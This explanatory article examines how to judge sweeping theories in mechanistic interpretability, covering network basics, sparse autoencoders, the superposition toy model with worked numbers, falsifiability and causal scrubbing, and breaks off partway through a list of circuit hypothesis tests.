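# How to judge sweeping theoretical claims in interpretability research

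## What interpretability research studies and what its theories claim

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are set by an automatic training process. Developers choose the data and the training process, but they don't choose the procedure that the finished network uses to translate a sentence or recognise a dog, and they almost never know what it is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network's mechanisms, which is being able to use that knowledge to predict what the network will do or to reach some other goal, such as controlling it.

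Most papers in the field describe a piece of one network. A few propose a unifying theory, or sweeping claim, that one principle explains the internals of many or all networks, including networks that nobody has examined. Several of these theories are hard to reconcile with each other. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, called the interpretation of a single neuron "practically meaningless", based mostly on experiments with networks whose widest hidden layer had twelve neurons. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argued that people can now understand most neurons one at a time, in models with up to trillions of weights.

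### How a network turns an input into activations

An input reaches a network as a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many neurons, and every neuron does the same small calculation: it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols,

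a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f, known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant therefore gives 2 for the inputs 3 and 4, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 4. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer's numbers are the output, such as a score for each kind of object that might be in the photograph.

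*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can record every weight and activation in a neural network. The network is still hard to understand because there are so many weights and activations, and they interact.

A layer with 500 neurons produces 500 activations for each input. These can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of neuron 12 plus 0.8 of neuron 40. A single neuron is the direction with all the weight on that neuron. Much of the field's theory is about whether the meaningful units are neurons or other directions.

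Interpretability researchers usually treat features as the meaningful units of a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve or the language of a text. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers also use the word for the neuron or direction that represents the property, which confuses what the network represents with which part of it does the representing. Even when "feature" refers only to the property, its definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and any theory about features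 inherits the looseness.

Features and neurons do not correspond one to one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One explanation is that the network represents more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colours. A layer with two neurons can represent red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), but the direction for a third colour must overlap with at least one of those. When the third colour is present, the reading for red or blue shifts as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why a network might still work despite this interference. If only a few features are active on any given input, most of the possible interference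 does not occur.

### The residual stream of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, and these need one more idea. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in:

state after a layer = state before it + the layer's output

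*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, a token's stream equals its starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

Two types of layer add to each token's stream. Attention layers, each with several heads working in parallel, copy information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector for "it" can include information the model has computed about an earlier noun. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately and contain the neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. We can therefore ask both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds when it does.

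The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, and no single coordinate is special. A researcher could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights on either side to compensate, and have a model that behaves exactly as before. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes individual neurons special, so asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only there. The stream also has less room, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because of these differences, evidence of crowding in one is not automatically evidence of crowding in the other.

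### The main tools

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network, such as probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, and those that alter it.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a network's activations. They train it on one layer's activations for many labelled inputs, such as a few thousand sentences marked true or false, then measure its accuracy on new sentences. The simplest and most common kind, a linear probe, consists of one direction in the activation space and a cut-off. Researchers treat high accuracy as evidence that the layer holds information about the labelled property. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a well-known paper by Marks and Tegmark, a linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones across a range of topics, according to *Beyond the Black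 Box* (2026). However, a probe detects only correlation, so the network may not use the information the probe finds.

**Saliency maps** are used for the narrower task of explaining why a network gave a particular output for a particular input. The method takes one input and one output, such as a photograph and its score for "dog", and returns a number for every pixel or word, which software usually displays as a heat map. In the simplest version, the number is a gradient, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The bright areas are meant to show which parts of the input the decision depended on.

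**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes in an activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum

x ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

where b is a constant vector, the d's are a learned dictionary of directions, and the c's say how much of each direction this particular input calls for. Training penalises two things at once, the error in the sum and the use of many nonzero c's, so a typical input ends up with a short list of active entries. The dictionary is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Anthropic researchers in 2023 turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 entries, which responded to things like DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The entries are meant to show which features the network represents. The researcher decides how large the dictionary is and how heavy the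 penalty on nonzero entries should be.

**Circuits.** A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. Circuit analysis produces a wiring diagram for a given network and task, meant to show how the network computes its answer as well as what it represents along the way. Olah and colleagues traced a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 back to earlier neurons and found that the weights made it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

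In an **intervention**, the researcher changes an activation while the network is running and measures the effect on the output, to show cause and not just correlation. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average value. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying on each pass through a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Patching replaces the activation with one from a different input. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". If copying an activation from the second run into the first changes the answer to "Rome", that activation carries information about the location, at least for this pair of sentences.

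### Three kinds of claim

A paper may use any of these tools and still be making one of three quite different kinds of claim.

The most modest kind of claim is a finding about one behaviour in one model. Olah and colleagues reported that certain neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own angle. They gave seven arguments for this. For example, images generated to make the neurons fire as strongly as possible showed curves. When they rotated photographs, one neuron stopped firing as another, tuned to a nearby angle, started. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the result behaved much like the original neurons. Someone who doubts the finding can check it by examining those neurons, but results from other networks could not refute it.

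Claims that a method works are harder to judge, because a method can work for one purpose and fail for another. In Anthropic's 2023 project, a human rater scored dictionary entries and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The dictionary entries scored far higher; Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. This is decent evidence that, in a small one-layer model, an SAE produces entries that people can interpret more easily than neurons. The scores don't show whether those entries are the units the network computes with.

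A unifying theory covers networks in general. *Zoom In* proposes one alongside its work on curve detectors, claiming that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The paper openly labels these claims speculative. It calls its evidence for the claim about different models "anecdotal", since that evidence consists of a couple of simple visual features found in several image networks. Later readers tend to remember the theory but forget that it was labeled speculative. The work on curve detectors, however solid, cannot support a claim about all networks. Most problems with sweeping theories begin when people count evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another.

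Five unifying theories have mattered most:

- **The information bottleneck (2015, 2017).** A network first fits its training labels and then spends most of its training discarding information about the input that it does not need. Critics later put the discarding phase down to how the researchers had rounded off activations, as *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) records.
- **Superposition (2020, 2022).** A network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions that rarely interfere because few are active at once.
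- **The linear representation hypothesis (2022, with a formal version in 2024).** Networks represent features as directions in activation space, though *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls this "not one hypothesis but a family".
- **Convergence of representations (2020, 2024).** Different networks come to represent the world in similar ways; the strongest version, the Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024, has them approaching a single shared model of reality.
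- **Already interpretable neurons (October 2026).** Most neurons have one main job that a person can describe, and superposition was the wrong explanation for the ones that seemed not to; Cammarata presents this as a "working hypothesis".

The theories are not independent. The usual form of superposition assumes that features are directions, so a serious failure of the linear representation hypothesis would undermine superposition too. The 2026 claim is largely an attack on superposition.

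### What follows when a theory is wrong

Researchers choose their tools based on their theories. If superposition is right, the mixture of things that a neuron responds to is close to arbitrary, so studying neurons directly is a waste of time and it makes sense to train an SAE and study that instead. Many researchers did so. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) observes that most current interpretability tools use learned features or directions in the residual stream, and few use neurons. Superposition was a large part of the case for this choice, though there were other reasons, such as the poor fit of automated descriptions of neurons. If superposition turns out to be mistaken, researchers spent a good share of several years' work studying an approximation of the network when they could have studied the network itself.

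Mistaken theories can also lead to bad safety decisions. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internals, and predicting how they will act in new situations. All of these depend on knowing where in a model to look. In "unlearning", for example, developers try to strip hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, from a finished model. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer with the wrong picture of how models store facts could release such a model believing the knowledge was gone. Theories of this kind also reach the public quickly. MIT Technology Review covered Cammarata's essay as a question of whether people could monitor and control AI more easily than experts had thought,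 according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

Researchers also cannot count on noticing when they have gone wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, even though those networks have learned nothing that could be explained.

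## Separating a theory into its component claims

Researchers have used the name "superposition hypothesis" for several claims: that superposition exists, that it is widespread in large language models, that it explains polysemantic neurons, and that interpretability therefore needs sparse autoencoders. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the others. An experiment that seems to support the whole theory usually supports only one claim, and the reader has to work out which.

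Claims about a mechanism differ in strength, and each strength calls for different evidence:

| Strength of the claim | Applied to superposition | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It happens somewhere | At least one trained network stores more features than it has dimensions | One clear example |
| It is common | Most large language models do this in most layers | Measurements on a fair sample of models and layers |
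| It is universal | Every network does this | An argument that covers networks nobody has examined; one exception refutes it |
| It causes something else | Superposition is why neurons are polysemantic | Tests that separate it from other possible causes |
| It settles which method to use | Researchers should study learned dictionaries instead of neurons | A comparison of the methods on a task that matters |

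The claims that a mechanism exists, is common, and is universal are progressively stronger, and each implies the ones before it. Claims about causes and methods are harder to rank this way. Superposition could cause every polysemantic neuron in one small network and be rare everywhere else. SAEs could be worth using even if the superposition hypothesis were false, simply because people find their dictionary entries easy to read.

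### The superposition hypothesis, premise by premise

The argument that took researchers from polysemantic neurons to sparse autoencoders has six steps:

1. Networks have features.
2. Features are directions in activation space.
3. There are more features than dimensions.
4. Features are sparse, so few are active at once.
5. This crowding is why neurons are polysemantic.
6. A learned dictionary can therefore recover the features.

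A theory can easily be improbable even when each of its steps is plausible. For illustration, suppose a reader gives each of the six steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the steps before it are true. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Whether networks have features depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature. On that definition, every network has endless features, including "cat plus car", and features trivially outnumber dimensions. They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but this would exclude any useful property that a network learns before people understand it. The substantive claim, which could be false, is what they call decomposability, meaning that activations break down into parts whose meanings do not depend on the values of the other parts. It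 is also a mistake to use a strict definition when claiming that features are meaningful and a loose one when counting them.

The claim that features are directions combines two claims. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the network writes each feature along a direction, from linear accessibility, where a later step can read the feature back with a linear calculation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of linear representation without linear accessibility, in which two features share a single number. One feature adds 1 to it when present and the other subtracts 1. A readout with a ReLU recovers both features unless they occur together, but the best linear readout captures only half the variation in each, however rare the features are. A linear probe that does badly is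 therefore poor evidence that a feature is missing. Superposition doesn't require every feature to be a direction, so known exceptions, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week, are evidence only against the claim that all features are directions.

A space with n dimensions holds at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so there is room for many more features than dimensions. Whether trained networks use this room is a separate claim, and the usual evidence for it is the size of SAE dictionaries. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls SAE studies "direct empirical evidence for superposition" because one of them extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions. This is weak evidence, since researchers choose the dictionary's size. Shi and colleagues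 report that a dictionary for that model had 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were in use. They also cite a caution from the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that 30 million entries would not establish 30 million features, because many probably overlap. Counting each entry as a feature assumes that features exist, are directions and are sparse, and that the SAE has found them.

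The case for sparsity is better. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. But the theory needs few features to be active at once, and rare features do not guarantee that. If a million features were each active on one token in a thousand, about a thousand would be active on a typical token. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions that one linear readout needs grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. To measure how many features are active at once in a real model, a researcher would first need a list of the model's features.

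### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues got around the missing list by inventing the features. In their toy model, the input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature by decree. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must compress the n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct the originals:

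h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that the network gives to one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ produces a reading for each feature, which measures how far h points along that feature's direction. The term b adds a constant to each reading. WᵀW describes how all the features are arranged. Its diagonal entries show how strongly the network stores each feature, and the off-diagonal entry in row i and column j shows how much feature j leaks into the reading for feature i.

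Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers set these importances by hand, as a stand-in for the fact that some features help a real network more than others. An error on an important feature costs more.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features, gives them perpendicular directions and drops the rest. Storing more never reduces the total error, because every extra feature leaks into the others whenever it is active. The ReLU changes this by turning negative readings into zero, so a negative leak into an absent feature causes no error. The remaining errors come from positive leaks and from features that are active together, and both become less frequent as sparsity rises. Once features are sparse enough, storing another one removes more error than its interference adds.

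Two features and one dimension are enough to show this. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can place them in opposite directions, +1 and −1, as in the example above. Shi and colleagues calculated the average squared error of each option for features that are either 0 or 1 and are present with probability p. Dropping one feature gives an error of p. Opposite directions fail only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². The features then cancel and the network recovers neither, so the average error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

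Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size on a grid of settings, varying the sparsity and making the second feature from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. Depending on the settings, the network did not store the second feature, stored both features in the one dimension, or used the dimension for the second feature alone. The borders between these outcomes were sharp, so small changes in the settings could switch the network from one to another, which they call a phase change.

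### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained the network on five features of varying importance, with only two dimensions to store them. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

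In a regular pentagon, each direction lies 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two. If the directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. The row of WᵀW for feature 1 is therefore

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

Suppose that feature 1 has the value 1, the others are absent and b is zero. The readings are then this row, and the ReLU turns them into (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31). The output for feature 1 is correct, but the outputs for its two neighbours should be 0, so the squared error is 0.19. A network that stored only two of the five features would have no error when one of those two was active and an error of 1 otherwise, which averages 0.6 if the features are equally common and important.

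The constants in b can remove the leak, but this makes the readings for weaker features too low. Stretching each direction to a length of 1.20 and setting every constant to −0.45 gives a perfect (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but a feature with the value 0.5 then gives a reading of only 0.28. The trained networks ended up with slightly negative constants and slightly longer directions.

The errors grow when several features are active. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, each gives a reading of 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gives 0.62. If all five have the value 1, their directions cancel. The network then gives the same output as it would if no features were active, and its squared error is 5, compared with 3 for a network that kept two features. At 90% sparsity, though, two or more features are active on only 8% of inputs, compared with 26% at 80% sparsity.

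Elhage and colleagues also calculated what share of a dimension each feature gets. For directions of length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. In the pentagon the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature gets 0.4 of a dimension, and the five shares add up to the two dimensions available. A feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions gets 0.5, and one with its own dimension gets 1.

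### What the toy model proves

The toy model proves that superposition can arise through ordinary training. The researchers invented the features, so they could check directly that the network stored more of them than it had dimensions.

Much of the theory was built into the toy model as an assumption. The researchers supplied separate features, made the network store them as directions, chose their sparsity, included more of them than would fit and penalised the network for dropping any. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the toy model as "designed to encourage superposition". The experiment is a good way to find out what training does under those conditions, but it cannot be evidence that language models meet them.

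The basic version doesn't contain neurons in the relevant sense either. Its compressed layer has no nonlinear function, so it resembles a transformer's residual stream more than an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the compressed layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. As sparsity rose, polysemantic neurons replaced those that stored a single feature. They acknowledged that this network gains nothing from the added ReLU and works around it where possible. They then trained a network that did need the ReLU, to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Giving each feature its own neurons takes two per feature, so the network could handle only 20 features that way. When features were sparse enough, it shared neurons between them and handled more.

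The toy results don't establish how common superposition is in large models or where in them it occurs. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition to carry over but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, some of which they suspected were quirks of the toy model. Even within toy models, the pattern depends on network width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that narrow networks store some features and nearly ignore others, even when all the features are alike, while wide networks store them all. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

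*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) provides some evidence from real models. It examined more than a hundred properties of text in the Pythia family of language models. According to Shi and colleagues, neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly. Superposition should produce this pattern, although the study did not try to show that there were more features than neurons. In middle layers, single neurons detected properties such as French text or program code. Deleting one French neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The amount of superposition may well differ between layers and between model sizes, in which case there is no single answer to whether language models use it.

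### How neurons can be polysemantic without superposition

Researchers often treat polysemanticity as a sign of superposition, or even as a synonym for it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that polysemanticity is a local property, which we can establish by studying one neuron, while superposition is a global one. Showing superposition conclusively requires finding more features than neurons. If we find a neuron that responds to cats and cars, we still don't know how many features the whole layer stores.

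Rotation alone can produce polysemantic neurons. If two neurons store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are perpendicular, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so there is no crowding or interference. Rotating the space by 45° gives each feature its own neuron.

Several features can also come to share a neuron by chance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which every feature could have had its own neuron, but the random starting weights pushed several features towards the same one, and some kinds of training then kept them there.

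Some calculations require neurons that mix inputs. The product of two numbers x and y equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a layer can multiply them using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Each neuron responds to both inputs, even though the layer represents only two things. A neuron can also seem mixed because the observer lacks the concept it responds to. For example, a neuron that responds to whales and bats but not to sharks or birds looks arbitrary to someone without the concept of a mammal.

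The inference from superposition to polysemanticity is sound. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, and each feature is a direction that involves at least one neuron, then some neuron must serve at least two features. The reverse inference, from polysemanticity to superposition, depends on how much of the polysemanticity in real models comes from rotation, chance and other causes. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured this in a trained model.

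### From the theory to a method

Even a proof that superposition is pervasive in large models would not settle how to study them. Elhage and colleagues listed three possible responses: train networks that don't use superposition, recover the features of ordinary networks with a learned dictionary, or combine the two. In their toy models, they could easily remove superposition by penalising activity in the compressed layer, though this made the models somewhat less accurate. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* presents the field's move from the superposition hypothesis to sparse autoencoders as a good example of how theory can lead to practical tools. That is a fair account of the history, but the move required assumptions beyond the hypothesis itself.

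Shi and colleagues list the assumptions behind a standard SAE: each feature occupies a single direction within a single layer, features are sparse enough for the method to separate, and the data favor one dictionary over the alternatives. An SAE will produce a dictionary whether or not these assumptions hold, so producing one is not evidence for superposition. If SAEs perform badly at practical tasks, that counts against the recommendation to use them, but networks might still store their features in superposition, in a form that SAEs handle poorly.

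### When evidence for one premise supports another

Philosophers of science have studied a general version of this problem. On a simple account of evidence, an observation supports any theory that predicts it. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, note that, awkwardly, evidence for a hypothesis would then also support that hypothesis combined with any unrelated claim.

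Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that features are directions and, if they are, a 50% chance that there are more of them than dimensions. The chance of superposition is then 30%. If a series of successful probes raises the first figure to 90%, the chance of superposition rises to 45%. That increase comes entirely from the first claim. The chance that there are more features than dimensions, given that features are directions, is still 50%, because the probes didn't test the number of features. They would have succeeded just as well on a network with only a few perpendicular feature directions.

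Votsis (2015), in *Unification*, calls a hypothesis "monstrous" to the extent that its parts are unconnected, like the body of Frankenstein's creature. Parts are connected if, for example, one makes another more or less probable, or if together they imply something that neither implies alone. He adapts an example of a monstrous hypothesis from Nelson Goodman: 8497 is not a prime number, the far side of the Moon is not flat, and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Sunday. All three claims are true, but learning one of them doesn't help with the others. For Votsis, whether parts are connected depends on facts about the world, not on how the theory is phrased.

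By this standard, superposition is a mixed case. The toy model's main contribution was to connect sparsity with the number of features a network stores. Before 2022, someone could accept that language contains a huge number of rare features without expecting networks to store them in shared dimensions. Now that researchers have seen this happen in training, evidence of sparse features is also some evidence of superposition. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence, because rotation and chance also produce them, and SAE dictionaries are weaker still.

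A defender of the theory could reply that superposition also explains things it was not designed to explain, and that this supports the theory as a whole. As superposition formed in the toy models, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Shi and colleagues describe a superposition model in which a network's loss is inversely proportional to its width, an exponent of 1. Open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close, but the analysis treated tokens as the features and examined only the output layer.

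How much credit a theory should get for unifying facts is disputed. In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid discuss the philosopher Wayne Myrvold's view that unification counts as evidence only when the theory makes one set of facts informative about another. They argue that it can also count when it was surprising that any single theory would fit all the facts. Conspiracy theories also connect many facts, but this is unsurprising because people can nearly always construct one. The prediction about width does fairly well here because it gives a number that could have come out differently. The link to adversarial examples does worse. Elhage and colleagues mention compelling explanations of these examples that do not involve superposition. Shi and colleagues describe one study in which features per dimension fell when researchers trained networks to resist adversarial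 attacks, and another in which a different measure of the number of features sometimes rose.

Predictions that need several premises at once would provide better evidence. In the toy models, features that often occur together get perpendicular directions where there is room, while features that rarely do end up overlapping. This pattern depends on features being directions, on there being too many features for all of them to be perpendicular, and on how often they are active together. If researchers found it in a large language model, using features identified without an SAE, the result would support all three premises together.

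## Whether a test could have proved the theory wrong

If researchers looked in a large language model for the pattern just described, they might not find it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it could fail a test in this way. A falsification test is an experiment with a possible outcome, stated in advance, that would count against the theory. The outcome has to be stated in advance because people who have already seen the results can nearly always describe them as what the theory predicted.

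A test can meet this definition and still be too easy. The psychologist Paul Meehl complained in 1967 that many theories in his field predicted only which of two groups would score higher. Two groups of people nearly always differ slightly, so with a large enough sample a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of getting the direction right. A physicist who predicts an exact number takes a bigger risk. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks for severe tests, which a theory would probably fail if it were false.

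### How far a result should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result matters:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the theory is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the theory that image networks depend on neurons that each respond to one feature, such as curves. One test is to look for such neurons. In a network with thousands of neurons, researchers will probably find some whether or not the network depends on them. A harder test is to delete the curve neurons and see whether the network gets worse at recognising round objects in particular. With some invented but reasonable chances, the results are:

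| Test | Chance of success if the theory is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for curve neurons | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Delete them and test on round objects | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |

Finding the neurons has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it barely changes the reader's belief. Ten such successes, even if fully independent, would raise that belief only to 42%. Passing the second test has a ratio of 12, although a true theory would fail it 40% of the time.

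Papers usually explain why their theory predicts the result. They less often estimate how likely the same result would be if the theory were false. That estimate requires a baseline, such as the same analysis run on a network with random weights.

### Leavitt and Morcos on intuition

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. They partly blamed pictures, because a striking image can make people feel that they understand a network even if the image is inaccurate. Their first example was saliency maps. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after researchers had randomised the network's weights. Seeing the maps made people no better at predicting a network's answers in one study, and only slightly better in another.

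Their second example was research on single neurons. One well-known neuron in a language model tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but deleting it hardly affected the model's ability to tell the two apart. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to one class of input. The networks largely did without such neurons, and some performed better. This is good evidence against the idea that networks need a neuron for each class, such as "dog", but weaker evidence about neurons for curves, which help to recognise many classes.

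They then improved a hypothesis in stages:

| Grade | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | They could exist without mattering, and there is no baseline for how many to expect |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, deleting selective neurons should lower accuracy | Tests cause and effect, but considers no rival theory |
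| Strong | Deleting curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If directions across many neurons matter more, deleting those should do more damage | Two rival theories predict different results |

Even the strong version could reject a true theory. If two neurons do the same job, deleting one may change very little.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that intervention-based research comes closer to this standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It also identifies serious problems with this research. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several different features can seem to control the same behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde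 and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field, but researchers still have to devise the tests.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a procedure for turning an explanation of a circuit into an experiment. This is possible because any such explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable.

Suppose a small model receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher's explanation is that part A of the model checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their answers, and part C and the third number are irrelevant. The test goes as follows:

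1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Work backwards from the output. For each part that the explanation treats as important, randomly pick another input for which the part should have the same value, and use the activation from that input. For part A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
3. For each part that the explanation treats as irrelevant, use the activation from any random input.
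4. Make all the replacements in the same run and measure how well the model performs.
5. Repeat this many times and take the average.

Redwood Research prefers swapping activations to setting them to zero, because a part of the model may never produce a zero in normal use. Zeroing it could break the model even if the part carries no relevant information. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well after a swap as it did before.

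The researchers first tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On their scale, 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled. Their full explanation, which made three claims, recovered 72%. Dropping one of the two more detailed claims raised this to 84%, and dropping the other instead raised it to 88%.

They also tested induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. If "Vernon Dursley" appears early in a passage and "Durs" appears later, these heads help the model predict "ley". A simple account of how they work recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then revised it to let information flow along more paths, and the new version recovered 86%.

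The 35% score is a good example of a test giving evidence against an explanation that many people had accepted. The 86% score is harder to interpret, because researchers can raise a score by claiming that more of the model matters. An explanation in which everything matters allows no replacements and scores 100%. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it sometimes passes an explanation that leaves out something important.

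The biggest problem is that nobody set a pass mark. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The team soon gave up interpretability research, partly because of these results. One member later suggested that few others had adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

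Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did set pass marks for their tests of the claim that language models implement their abilities through small subnetworks, or circuits. (This is a different team from the Shi and colleagues who wrote about superposition.) Two of the six circuits they tested were synthetic, compiled into a transformer from a known program. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. One of these completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

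To run a circuit on its own, they replaced whatever came in from the rest of the model, either with zeros or with activations from an altered input, such as the same sentence with 1901 as the first year. They then ran three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the inputs. The team accepted anything from 40% to 60%.
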